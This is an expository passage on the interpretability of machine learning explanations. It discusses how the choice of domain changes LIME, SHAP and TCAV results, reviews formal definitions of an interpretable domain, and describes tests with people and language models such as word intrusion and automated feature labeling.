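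They ran a larger test on photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, using the classifier Inception v3. They cut each photograph into between 5 and 40 patches and compared 11 ways of coloring the hidden ones. For each number of hidden patches, they tried 100 random selections and measured how far the probability of the original top class moved. Painting patches in their average color removed less information than any of the other ten methods, which all removed about the same amount. The gap grew as the patches got smaller, because a small patch tends to be nearly uniform and so changes little when painted in its average color.

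This experiment measured the classifier's predictions, not LIME's scores, but the consequence for the scores is fairly clear. If a patch looks the same after LIME "hides" it, the output will barely change, and the patch will get a score near zero even if the model relies on it.

For this reason, Sokol and Flach doubt a famous demonstration by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which LIME indicated that a classifier was using snow in the background to tell wolves from Eskimo dogs. Snow painted in its average color is off-white and still looks like snow. But this flaw should make LIME underestimate the snow's importance, so it is not a strong reason to doubt an explanation that identified the snow. It is a better reason to distrust an explanation that omits a plain background.

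No single color is reliable for every picture. White did about as well as black on average, but Sokol and Flach warn that it may be ineffective on a snowy scene.

### Ranges of age and categories of race

LIME commonly divides a numeric column into quartiles, ranges that each hold a quarter of the rows. Sokol and Flach compared quartiles with ranges chosen by a decision tree, which splits the data where the outcome changes. Using data on wines, breast tumors, house prices and diabetes, they measured how uniform the outcomes were within each cell formed by combining ranges from different columns. Outcomes were more uniform in the tree's cells even when there were fewer of them, with 80 cells against 441 for quartiles on house prices and 224 against 428 on diabetes.

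They used the recorded outcomes in place of a model's predictions, so these figures show that quartiles can fit the data poorly, not how much an explanation would change. But they also analyzed the linear model that LIME fits and concluded that moving the boundaries can sometimes produce opposing explanations.

Suppose a model scores people in their 20s at 0.2, people in their 30s at 0.5 and people in their 40s at 0.8, with equal numbers in each group, and the applicant is 35. If age is the only column and every example is weighted equally, the linear model's weight for her age range is the average score inside the range minus the average outside it.

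- If her range is 30–49, the average is 0.65 inside and 0.2 outside, so her age gets a weight of +0.45.
- If her range is 20–39, the average is 0.35 inside and 0.8 outside, so her age gets a weight of −0.45.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, looked for such effects in real data. Using their main dataset of 46,144 people in Virginia, they trained a model that combines many decision trees to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They then used SHAP to rank the inputs by importance.

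In the first set of experiments, the model was retrained each time the age ranges changed. For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking of inputs by importance. Where it had ranked first, it frequently dropped by three to five places. These shifts combine the effect of changing the domain with the effect of changing the model, because training on coarser ages produces a different model.

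The second set is more relevant here because the model stayed fixed. For one person, age was the most important input when SHAP received exact ages. Hwang and colleagues then divided age into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each age with the median of its range. Age fell to fifth, and both explanations agreed with the model's decision. Their intuition is that SHAP compares a person's values with those of other people, and an exact age can be unusual even when the range around it is common. For example, few people in a dataset may be exactly 22 even if many are under 50.

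An optimization program also searched for the range boundaries that would push age as far down the ranking as possible while preserving fidelity, defined as the share of people for whom the SHAP scores still add up to the model's original yes-or-no prediction. These boundaries generally pushed age further down than equal-width ranges did. Fidelity on the income data was 88.6% with two ranges and about 94.6% with seven.

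Race was even easier to hide. On a second dataset, about public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category and everyone else into another brought the importance of race close to zero, and fidelity was still 98%.

These explanations can be slightly inaccurate, because they describe how the model treats rounded ages, while applicants get decisions based on their exact ages. SHAP's scores add up to the model's output for whatever input SHAP receives, so a fidelity below 100% means that the recoding changed the predicted outcome for some people. Few auditors would be alarmed by a fidelity of 98%, though.

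### The pictures that define a concept

A TCAV user who swaps the pictures that define a concept also changes the domain. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed how much this can matter in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They explained the same network, which recognizes 365 kinds of scene, first with ADE20k and then with Pascal, two collections of photographs in which people had labeled the objects.

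One method fits a formula that predicts the network's answer from the objects in a photograph. With the ADE20k image collection, the main concepts for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink. With the Pascal collection, they were plaything and road. The results did not always differ this much. For "bedroom", "bed" came first with both collections. Another method names neurons after the objects they respond to. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names from the two collections, including one named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

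These two comparisons change the available concepts as well as the pictures, but a third changes only the pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues built TCAV's concept vectors for the same 32 concept names from each collection and measured the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.078, although the vectors were reasonably good at detecting their concepts within their own collection. So the word "rock" in two explanations could refer to almost unrelated directions in the network.

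A more recent experiment suggests a reason. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a classifier to detect horses from a network's activations, and collected pictures without horses that it misclassified as horses. They then trained a second classifier with these pictures as its "horse" examples, so none of its training pictures contained a horse. They did the same for 148 concepts. On average, the normal classifiers were right 81% of the time and the ones trained on mistakes 74%, where guessing would score 50%.

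The two vectors for each concept also had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet," different objects found in similar settings. A concept vector therefore seems to detect largely whatever tends to appear with the concept in the user's pictures, which will differ between collections. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k pictures.

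Some of the variation between concept vectors is just chance, and there is a neat way to separate it from the rest. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, analyze a simple kind of concept vector: the average activation for pictures with the concept minus the average for pictures without it. Over repeated random samples, this vector has

mean = μ₁ − μ₀  and  covariance = Σ₁/*n*₁ + Σ₀/*n*₀

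where μ₁ and Σ₁ are the mean and covariance of the activations for the kind of picture that contains the concept, μ₀ and Σ₀ are the same for the other kind, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of pictures. The covariance, which measures how much the vector varies between samples, shrinks as the user adds pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found a similar pattern in four types of data, with the variance falling roughly in proportion to one over the number of random examples.

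Adding pictures of the same kind does not change μ₀. If the user compares stripes with street scenes instead of fabrics, the vector will converge to a different direction, however many pictures there are. Schnoor and colleagues call the choice of comparison pictures "rather arbitrary" and warn that it leaves TCAV scores open to manipulation.

### Errors, or answers to different questions?

The variation in these results can be read as an error that better methods should remove. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to arbitrary design choices among the failings of explanation methods. In its survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods, 26.5% named unclear parameter choices as a problem.

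Some of the variation is clearly error, because the method misses a definite goal. Chance differences between samples of pictures give no information about the model. A patch that is still recognizable after LIME "hides" it has not really been hidden, and a "horse" vector that mostly detects the surroundings of horses does not represent what the user asked about.

The worked example, by contrast, involves no sampling or approximation. Both sets of shares follow exactly from the model's outputs for the eight possible combinations of job, savings and guarantor, so neither set describes the model more accurately than the other.

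This supports a second reading, on which explanations in different domains answer different questions and can all be correct. Naudot and colleagues argue in terms of game theory that grouping the players differently creates a new game, so scores from different groupings are not directly comparable. Sokol and Flach likewise hold that the choice of terms defines the question an explanation answers.

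One can tell which reading fits a particular disagreement by writing out both explanations in full, including the items, what it means for an item to be absent, and the comparison group. The two explanations for the 35-year-old become "people aged 30 to 49 score higher on average than people in their 20s" and "people aged 20 to 39 score lower on average than people in their 40s." Both are true, and they seemed to conflict only because a single weight for "age" leaves out the comparison. If two explanations still contradict each other when written out in full, at least one is wrong.

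The second reading therefore works only if whoever gives an explanation also states its domain. Naudot and colleagues ask analysts to specify which inputs they treat as a unit, how they chose the grouping and what question the scores are meant to answer. Many researchers leave out the question. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to review 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences, and found that 77% proposed a new method but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. Without a stated goal, nobody can tell whether a change in the explanation is an error.

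The explainer must also justify the domain, because a true answer to an irrelevant question can mislead. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) requires the context in which an explanation is interpreted to match the one in which it was produced. It also assumes that the vocabulary is comprehensive enough to reveal at least part of the model's logic.

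Their example shows how much depends on that assumption. To explain a network that judges whether a person in a photograph is young, they generated altered versions of the photograph. Giving one man gray hair made the network classify him as old, but adding glasses did not. If the vocabulary had included glasses but not hair color, the explanation could not have included what changed the network's answer. They chose the vocabulary by taking the labels in the dataset that correlated most with the one being predicted. This rule is clear and reasonable, but the network could still rely on something nobody had labeled.

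Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest another kind of justification, which is to define concepts with pictures similar to those the model trained on. This would rule out some poor choices, such as using pictures of farms to explain a model of indoor scenes, but would often leave several acceptable collections.

### Choosing a flattering domain

Anyone with an interest in the result can use the freedom that remains. Suppose the lender from the worked example doesn't want to admit that guarantors matter, perhaps because few applicants from poorer families can find one. It could merge the job and savings into an item called "own resources." Adding a guarantor would then make no difference, because a job and savings are already enough when own resources are present, and the job that the model requires is missing when they are absent. Own resources would get all 12 points and the guarantor would get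 0.

That calculation is correct, and "own resources" is a natural category. But for an applicant with a job and no savings, whether she gets the points depends on the guarantor. The lender could disclose its grouping and still leave most readers with a false belief about the model.

Hwang and colleagues describe a similar situation in which a company controls the model and prepares the data for an auditor, who can query the model but not look inside it. The auditor runs SHAP herself and honestly reports that age has little importance. Dividing age into ranges is standard practice, so nothing looks suspicious. If the company declared that it had used five age ranges, she still would not learn that it had tried hundreds of other boundaries first.

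Bjøru and colleagues would count this as bias, since they list strategically restricting an explanation's scope as one way it can be unfaithful. But Hwang and colleagues' fidelity scores show that a check on outputs would often miss it. To detect it, the auditor needs the original data and the freedom to try other domains.

Hwang and colleagues offer no technical defense, but recommend that audits cover decisions about data preparation as well as the model. An auditor could also fix the ranges before anyone has seen the scores, or ask for results under several reasonable groupings. In the lender's case, the auditor would see from those results that the guarantor's share can be 0 or 2 depending on the grouping, but would still have to decide which groupings are reasonable and for whom.

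## Can a formal test show that a domain is interpretable?

A formal test would take a domain as input and classify it as interpretable or not, without asking anyone. Such a test could save an auditor a lot of argument over which groupings are reasonable. Researchers have suggested several properties that it could measure, but an unreadable domain can have any of them. More recent work defines interpretability precisely by adding a description of the reader as a second input.

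### Small, sparse and short domains

Size is the easiest property to check. Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *TIP*, ask whether a definition of interpretability should reflect the common finding that people can hold only about seven items in mind. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a linear model that is formally simple but explains very little to a person because it has hundreds of factors.

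A domain's size doesn't show whether people can interpret it. Three undocumented spreadsheet columns called V1, V2 and V3 make up a tiny domain that nobody can read, while English has hundreds of thousands of words and people explain things in it every day. An explanation usually has to be short, but it can draw on a large domain.

A domain is sparse if only a few of its items are "on" for any given input, but a sparse domain can still be uninterpretable. Suppose a program adds up a photograph's pixel values and uses the last four digits of the total to assign the photograph to one of 10,000 numbered bins. Exactly one item is on for each photograph, so the domain is about as sparse as it can be, yet a viewer can't learn what a photograph shows from knowing that it is in bin 4,071. Marconato and colleagues call the relationship between sparsity and interpretability unclear, and Barbiero and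 colleagues treat sparsity as an optional design choice.

The bins also have a very short description, since the program needs only a few lines. The standard measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity,

*K*(*x*) = min { |*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

which is the length of the shortest program *p* that makes a universal computer *U* output *x*. Cope and McBurney use it to measure how compactly an explainee stores information, and note that it is not computable. A practical test would therefore need a substitute, such as the size of a compressed file. Even a perfect measure would rank domains badly, because it would favor the bins over a word like "chair." Small children use that word correctly, but nobody knows a short program that picks out the photographs with chairs in them.

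### Domains that make questions cheap to answer

Another idea is to measure how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model's decisions. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, use this to compare types of model. They treat a model as a function from a string of 0s and 1s to a single 0 or 1, and ask three questions about a decision:

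- How few inputs would have to change to reverse it?
- What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it, whatever the other inputs are?
- If some inputs are fixed, how many combinations of the others make the model output 1?

They proved how hard each question is to answer for decision diagrams (which generalize decision trees), perceptrons (which compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold), and neural networks with hidden layers.

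| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest guarantee | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of combinations | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. #P-complete problems are hard counting problems. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the other classes, and most researchers think Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. The results mostly match the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than deep networks, although the comparison between trees and perceptrons depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues also proved, under a further assumption about complexity classes, that "fewest changes" is easier to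 answer for a certain type of network with 6 layers than for one with 36.

None of this depends on what the inputs stand for. To find the fewest input changes that would reverse a perceptron's decision, an algorithm ranks the inputs by how strongly each supports the decision, then flips the strongest ones. It runs equally fast whether the inputs are called "has savings" and "has a guarantor" or "column 17" and "column 42." But an applicant who is told only to flip columns 17 and 42 can't use that answer, even though it is correct. Barceló and colleagues present their work as a study of how well a formal notion of interpretability matches popular opinion about a subjective one, and they don't claim to have found the right definition.

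Replacing every name in a vocabulary with a made-up word doesn't change size, sparsity or the amount of computation, and it barely changes description length. A test based on these properties must therefore give practically the same result before and after the replacement. A patient reader could learn made-up words for red and striped, but probably not for the 10,000 bins, because people can't see a pixel total.

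### Disentanglement

Disentanglement is a more promising property, because it concerns what the items stand for. Researchers who use the term assume that a few underlying factors, such as an object's size, color and position, generate each picture. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one of the representation's variables.

A disentangled representation can still be unreadable. Suppose a variable encodes an object's size by assigning a random number to each of a thousand sizes. The variable depends only on size, but a person watching it couldn't tell whether the object was growing or shrinking.

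There is also a limit on what anyone can learn about disentanglement from data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, consider two or more statistically independent factors *z* = (*z*₁, …, *z*_d). They prove that infinitely many one-to-one functions *f* have both of these properties:

- *f*(*z*) has exactly the same probability distribution as *z*.
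- ∂*f*ᵢ/∂*z*ⱼ ≠ 0 for every *i* and *j*, almost everywhere, so each new factor depends on all the old ones.

For example, suppose a program draws rectangles by picking the logarithms of width and height independently from one bell curve centered on zero. Now define

*u* = (log width + log height)/√2  and  *v* = (log width − log height)/√2

Here *u* depends only on the rectangle's area and *v* only on its proportions. Because a pair of identical, independent bell curves is unchanged by rotation, *u* and *v* are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A program that picked area and proportions in this way would draw exactly the same mix of rectangles. An algorithm given only the drawings can't determine which program made them, so any representation it learns will be entangled with respect to at least one of the two pairs.

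The theorem covers independent factors, and it doesn't apply when the algorithm has labels or suitable assumptions about the data. Locatello and colleagues say that learning disentangled representations may still be possible in practice. But when they trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets, the random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they couldn't pick out the good models without the true labels. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that a representation can count as disentangled by one measure but not by another.

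The theorem rules out any procedure that can certify for arbitrary data, without labels, that a set of variables matches the true factors. It does not rule out a formal test of interpretability, because variables can be readable without matching the true factors. Width and height are readable, and so are area and proportions, even though each pair is entangled with respect to the other. True factors can also be unreadable. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, most people don't understand the biological processes that make an apple look ripe, although everyone who can see color understands "red." They cite the theorem as a reason to doubt that anyone can learn interpretable representations without supervision or strong assumptions. This inference is reasonable but goes beyond what Locatello and colleagues proved.

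### The name-transfer game

Marconato and colleagues define interpretability in relation to a person. In their framework, a machine and a person receive the same input. The machine turns it into a list of variables, *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on, and the person turns it into her own concepts, *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on. An explanation in terms of the machine's variables is useful to her only if she can name those variables correctly.

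She does this in an imaginary game. She has a set of knobs, one for each of her concepts, and a display of the machine's variables. In the simplest version, turning the "size" knob changes the size of the object and leaves her other concepts alone. If she can work out which variable goes with size, she calls that variable "size" too. The two sets of concepts are aligned if each variable that she is supposed to understand has the form

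*M*ⱼ = μⱼ(*H*_π(j), *N*ⱼ)

where π(*j*) is the number of the concept that variable *j* follows, μⱼ describes how it follows that concept, and *N*ⱼ is random noise. Two conditions apply:

- **D1:** As long as that one concept stays fixed, *M*ⱼ doesn't change when someone changes the others.
- **D2:** Averaged over the noise, *M*ⱼ always rises as the concept rises, or always falls.

Suppose the person's concepts are size, from 1 to 5, and color, on a numbered scale from yellow to red. This is what she would see as she turns the size knob:

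| Machine variable | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Shuffled copy of size | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Size plus color, with color at 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Size plus color, with color at 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The variable equal to size meets both conditions. The shuffled copy meets D1, because the color knob has no effect on it, but it fails D2 because it jumps up and down as size increases. The sum of size and color fails D1 because both knobs change it. A sum of 5 could come from size 4 and color 1, or from size 2 and color 3.

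Marconato and colleagues prove that D1 is equivalent to disentanglement, so alignment is a stronger requirement. D2 is their deliberately cautious guess at what a person can follow. Someone could memorize the shuffled row above, but not a shuffled list of a thousand sizes. Some variables that fail D2 are also easy to understand, such as the absolute difference between an object's size and the average.

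Marconato and colleagues relax the conditions when several variables belong together. For instance, a machine may record an object's position as a distance and an angle, while a person thinks in terms of left-right and up-down. D2 then requires a reversible conversion between the two that the person can simulate in her head. They acknowledge that whether she can do this depends on her knowledge and cognitive limits, and suggest user studies to assess it. This version of the formal definition contains a condition that only experiments on people can check.

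### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when a variable meant to represent one concept also carries information about another. It is a particular problem for concept bottleneck models, because their explanations rely on a variable labeled "fur" representing only fur.

The concepts "fur" and "tail" shouldn't help a model tell cats from dogs, since both animals normally have both. But if a model limited to these concepts gives furry dogs a fur score of 0.91 and furry cats a score of 0.93, the last part of the model can use that difference to identify the species. An explanation that credits "fur" for the decision would be misleading. A check against yes-or-no labels would not detect the problem, because both scores round to "has fur."

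Marconato and colleagues describe a network that learns to predict the shape and size of simple white shapes on a black background. Its training pictures have correct labels for both, and the shape is always in the center. In later pictures, the shape is near the top-right or bottom-left corner, and a second model has to predict which corner is nearer using only the first network's shape and size variables. It can do better than chance, so those variables must contain information about position.

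Marconato and colleagues measure leakage as the difference in average log-likelihood between the best predictor that uses the concept variables and the best one that ignores them. This difference is zero if the variables contain no information about the factors that determine the answer. Aligned variables therefore can't leak information about concepts other than their own. Marconato and colleagues argue that the underlying cause of leakage is a failure to keep the concepts separate, while other researchers blame the use of continuous scores for yes-or-no concepts.

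### What the match takes for granted

In this framework, the person's concepts are "understandable by definition." D1 and D2 can show that a machine's variable matches her concept of size, but not that size belongs in an interpretable domain, because the framework assumes that from the start.

Marconato and colleagues propose statistics for measuring D1 and D2, but these require examples that the person has labeled with her own concepts, since strangers may attach a different meaning to the same word. If the machine's variables are already aligned with her concepts, changing each variable once is enough to match them, so ten yes-or-no concepts would take about ten examples. If not, finding the right conversion might take up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, examples.

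Even a perfect match doesn't guarantee she will understand an explanation, since she may be distracted or overloaded. A perfect match isn't necessary either, because people communicate well with words they understand slightly differently, and only the concepts that appear in explanations need to match.

### The Standard Interpretable Model

Barbiero and colleagues aim for a general theory from which researchers can derive tests and also build models that pass them. The target user in their main example is a "bounded formal user," who has a fixed vocabulary, a rule that gives each item a value for each object, and limited computing ability. Such a user might judge an object to be round to degree 0.9 and small to degree 0.3, and multiply the two to get 0.27 for "small and round." A model is interpretable to this user if it satisfies three premises:

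1. The model and the user agree on what each concept means.
2. The model's output depends only on those concepts.
3. The model combines the concepts only in ways that the user can follow, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions.

The theory turns each premise into a symmetry, a statement about what happens when something changes. For the first premise, let *c*ʰ(*z*) be the user's score for a concept on object *z*, and *c*(*z*) the model's score. Take any transformation *g* that raises the user's score, such as enlarging an apple when the concept is size. The model's score must then satisfy

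*c*(*g*·*z*) = ρ(*c*(*z*)), with ρ(*s*) > *s*

Whatever raises the user's score must also raise the model's score, though the size of the increase doesn't matter. A researcher can test this by checking whether the model ranks pairs of objects the same way the user did.

The second premise requires the output to stay the same whenever a change to the input leaves every concept score the same. The third premise depends on which relationships the user can follow. If the user can follow only straight-line relationships, the model's output at a concept value must equal the average of its outputs at equal distances on either side. A straight line meets this condition, but *c*² doesn't, because the average of (*c* + δ)² and (*c* − δ)² is *c*² + δ² rather than *c*².

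The concept symmetry agrees with D1 and D2 on all three variables in the table. The variable equal to size passes. The shuffled copy fails because it falls from 5 to 1 as size increases from 2 to 3. The sum also fails, because it falls when an object's size increases by one step and its color decreases by two.

But it seems to allow some leakage. For a yes-or-no concept, Barbiero and colleagues require the model to score every object that has the concept above every object that lacks it. The leaky "fur" scores of 0.91 and 0.93 meet that requirement as long as hairless animals score lower. The other two premises concern what the model does with its scores, so they don't exclude the leaky scores either.

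### What the experiments found

Barbiero and colleagues first tested whether models that handle both pictures and text rank redness correctly. They made copies of a handwritten digit, each redder than the last, and asked the models which of two copies was redder. The three models (CLIP, Moondream2 and Qwen2) disagreed with one another in most cases and often got the order wrong. Moondream2 and Qwen2 sometimes changed their answers when the two pictures swapped places. The researchers then used Moondream2's internal representation to match each test picture to the most similar example in a set already sorted by redness. This recovered the correct order perfectly, so the information was in the representation, but the model didn't use it properly in its answers.

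The test of the second premise used a score that is 0 when the output depends only on the explanation's terms and 1 when it doesn't depend on them at all. The score was above 0.8 for Qwen2.5, a language model that wrote out its reasoning along with its answer. In Steerling-8B, a language model built around about 33,000 labeled concepts, the 500 or so most active concepts were enough to bring the score below 0.1, but that is still too many for a person to inspect. Keeping only 16 concepts made the output depend only on those concepts, but the model's predictions got worse.

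Finally, they trained small language models on simple stories, using 623 concepts. A model that had to predict each word from the concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model (lower perplexity means better prediction of new text). Adding a "residual," a second path for information that the concepts miss, closed most of the gap. In the version that Barbiero and colleagues designed, the residual can't influence how the concept part learns. Activating a group of related concepts in this version more than doubled the probability of the words associated with them.

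They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design," but their results support a weaker conclusion. When they switched the residual off, perplexity returned to roughly the level of the concept-only model, so most of the improvement came from information outside the vocabulary. The design lets a researcher see how much the concepts contribute and steer the model through them, but the complete model's output also depends on the residual.

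Software extracted the 623 concepts automatically, so no person judged whether they were readable. The experiments show that a model can follow a given vocabulary, but they don't test whether the vocabulary was a good one.

### Who describes the user?

This theory easily accommodates Cope and McBurney's point that a domain may be interpretable only to some agents, since the user is one of its inputs. Their other point, that no formal procedure determines whether a domain is interpretable, is harder to answer. Barbiero and colleagues say that once the premises are fixed, checking whether a model satisfies them is a mathematical problem that needs no user study. But the choice of premises, they say, depends on the user, and they recommend user studies for making it. They compare changing the premises to changing Euclid's postulates, which produces a different but consistent geometry.

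The difficulty therefore now lies in describing the user. The mathematics allows a user whose vocabulary is the 10,000 bins of pixel totals. A model that looks up the bin and applies a short rule could satisfy all three premises for this user, but no real person would understand its explanations.

Moving the difficulty is still useful because a claim that a model is interpretable to a described user can be proved false. The redness experiment shows that testing such claims catches real errors. An auditor can also dispute the description of the user separately from the mathematics. Barbiero and colleagues leave open whether their three premises cover everything that interpretability requires.

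### Tests relative to a user or another model

Other formal definitions also take the reader as an input. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) calls a function *m* interpretable to a user if

τ(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(τ(*x*))

for every input *x*. Here τ translates the model's inputs and outputs into the user's terms, and *h* is the user's own way of predicting. The user can translate the input and then predict, or run the model and then translate its output, and must get the same result both ways. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) uses the same idea and fixes in advance a translation into representations "meaningful to a given user." The translation τ thus does the work of an interpretable domain, and someone has to supply it.

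These definitions formalize a proposal by Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) that a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) objects that whether a user can do this depends on which tools she may use. Every network is perfectly interpretable if she may use any tool, since she can run a second copy of the network, but most of modern science is uninterpretable if she may use none. A formal description of the user therefore has to include her tools as well as her vocabulary.

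*The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (2021) defines interpretability relative to any system, not only a reader. System B is interpretable by system A on an input if A can process that input and its output differs from B's by less than a chosen amount, δ. The degree of interpretability is the share of inputs on which this holds. Under this definition, too, a copy of a network interprets the original perfectly.

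Dhurandhar and colleagues look at improvement instead of agreement. They write that interpretability "is not an absolute concept" and define it relative to a target model, which may be a person or a simple program. A procedure is δ-interpretable if it turns the target model *M* into a model *M*′ of the same type such that

error(*M*′) ≤ δ × error(*M*)

If advice from a complex model reduces a simple model's error rate from 20% to 15%, then δ is 0.75. Lower values are better, and a value above 1 means the advice increased the error rate. They compare this to judging a teacher by how much a student's results improve. In one of their examples, an engineer read a program-generated list of rules and used it to improve a semiconductor factory's output.

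The requirement that the target stay the same type matters because it means the advice must be in a form the target can use. In another example, the target is a linear model that predicts medical costs from 32 groups of diagnoses, while the complex model uses 264. Advice about how two diagnoses interact would not help the linear model, which cannot represent interactions.

This makes the definition measurable, but readability is again an assumption. Dhurandhar and colleagues choose target models that experts can supposedly read, such as the linear model with 32 named groups. The error rates and δ would be the same if the groups had no names. If the target were a large neural network, a procedure could achieve an excellent δ using information that no person understood.

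### Conditional and unconditional tests

Formal tests exist, but they depend on a description of the user. Given a vocabulary, the user's scores for some objects and a limit on what she can follow, a computer can check whether a model fits that description. The check is only as good as the description, which has to come from testing people or from assumptions about them.

An unconditional test, which would take only the domain as input and give one verdict for everyone, can't be right for both a person who can read the domain and a person who can't. Redefining the verdict could avoid this problem, but "interpretable to someone" would include any private code that two people share, and "interpretable to everyone" would exclude every written language. "Interpretable to most adults who read English" is more sensible, but it specifies a group of users, which would make the test conditional.

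This argument is informal, and it assumes that interpretability depends on the reader. The disentanglement theorem and the definitions above don't prove that an unconditional test is impossible, and it is unclear whether anyone has tried to prove it. A proof would need a definition of "interpretable" that doesn't refer to a reader, and researchers haven't agreed on one.

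## What do tests with people and language models measure?

Without a formal test, researchers can check whether a set of terms is readable by giving a person or, increasingly, a language model a task that requires understanding the terms. The most common tasks are spotting an item that doesn't belong, naming what some examples have in common, and predicting what a model will do.

### Finding the intruder

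An early test of this kind concerned topic models, which find themes in large collections of text. A topic model learns a number of "topics," each of which gives every word a probability, and describes a document as a mixture of them. The topics have no names, so people look at the most probable words and guess the theme. Researchers usually took it for granted that the topics were meaningful. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested this with a task called word intrusion:

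1. They picked a topic at random and took its five most probable words.
2. They added an intruder, a word that was improbable in this topic but probable in another one. The second condition kept people from spotting the intruder just because it was rare.
3. They shuffled the six words and asked people which one didn't belong.

One test adds an intruder, a word from outside the topic, to a topic's top words and asks people to find it. In the list "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow," most people pick "apple," but in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire," they can only guess. Eight paid online workers saw each list, and a topic's score is the share who found the intruder. One topic from *New York Times* articles had the top words "committee," "legislation," "proposal," "republican" and "taxis." Seven of the eight workers wrongly picked "taxis" as the intruder.

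A second task tested how the models assigned topics to documents. Workers saw a document's title and opening sentences along with four topics, and had to find the topic that the model had given a low probability for that document.

Chang and colleagues fitted three types of topic model to 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. They also measured how well each model predicted the words of documents it had not seen. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, generally predicted best. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, the words that appeared in a new document had an average rank of 852 in its predictions, against 930 for the runner-up (lower is better). However, its topics did worst in the tests with people.

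Chang and colleagues suggest that the test itself may be partly responsible, because an intruder taken from one topic may fit quite well in a closely related one. Even so, better statistical fit generally went with worse human scores, so fit was a poor substitute for asking people.

The researchers also adapted the task to their judges. They removed proper nouns because early trials required too much encyclopedic knowledge, and they told people to focus on meaning and ignore spelling and grammar. A list of words that all begin with "w" would probably fail the test under those instructions, although the pattern is easy to name and Cunningham and colleagues found a dictionary feature for it.

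*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a version of this task for neural networks in which people see two pictures and say which one strongly activates some part of the network. For sparse autoencoders, Paulo and Belrose used short excerpts of text. A judge saw four excerpts that activated a dictionary feature and one intruder that did not. The active words were highlighted in the four excerpts, and random words were highlighted in the intruder. Guessing would give 20% accuracy. On 56 features from a small language model, people averaged 65%. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven.

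A feature can pass this test even if no short phrase describes it, as long as people can see what its examples have in common.

### Naming and predicting

In a naming test, the judge describes what a group of examples shares. A name alone is weak evidence, because people and language models can nearly always come up with one. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, inspected 200 random features from a dictionary for Google's Gemma 3 27B model, along with their labels on Neuronpedia, a public website about such features. For 155 features, the examples that activated the feature most strongly showed no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, 23 had an accurate label, which is 11.5% of the sample.

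A better way to check a name is a simulation test, which measures whether someone can use the name to make predictions. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) gives a similar definition for entire models. One model is more comprehensible than another for a given task if a person makes fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases drawn randomly from that task.

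They distinguish being able to apply a rule from finding it plausible. Anyone could apply the rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones, but nobody would believe it. They also collected about 3,000 judgments from 390 people on the plausibility of rules learned from four datasets. People did not prefer the shorter rules, and on two of the datasets they somewhat preferred longer ones. Asking people which explanation they find convincing therefore tests something different from asking them to use an explanation.

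### Automated scoring

A sparse autoencoder has too many features for people to label and test by hand, so researchers leave both jobs to language models, as Cunningham and colleagues did. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train sparse autoencoders, gives an example of a simpler version of their test. In the 15 excerpts that activated one feature most strongly, the highlighted words were mostly "round" and "circular," as in a round mosquito bite and circular features on the Moon. The label described the feature as responding to words for round or circular shapes. A judge model then received this label and 15 new excerpts and had to pick the ones that would activate the feature.

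One of the new excerpts mentions a circular silver bezel, which is an easy case. Another mentions the eleventh round of a racing season. The label is about shapes, so the judge has to decide whether the feature responds to that meaning or just to the word "round".

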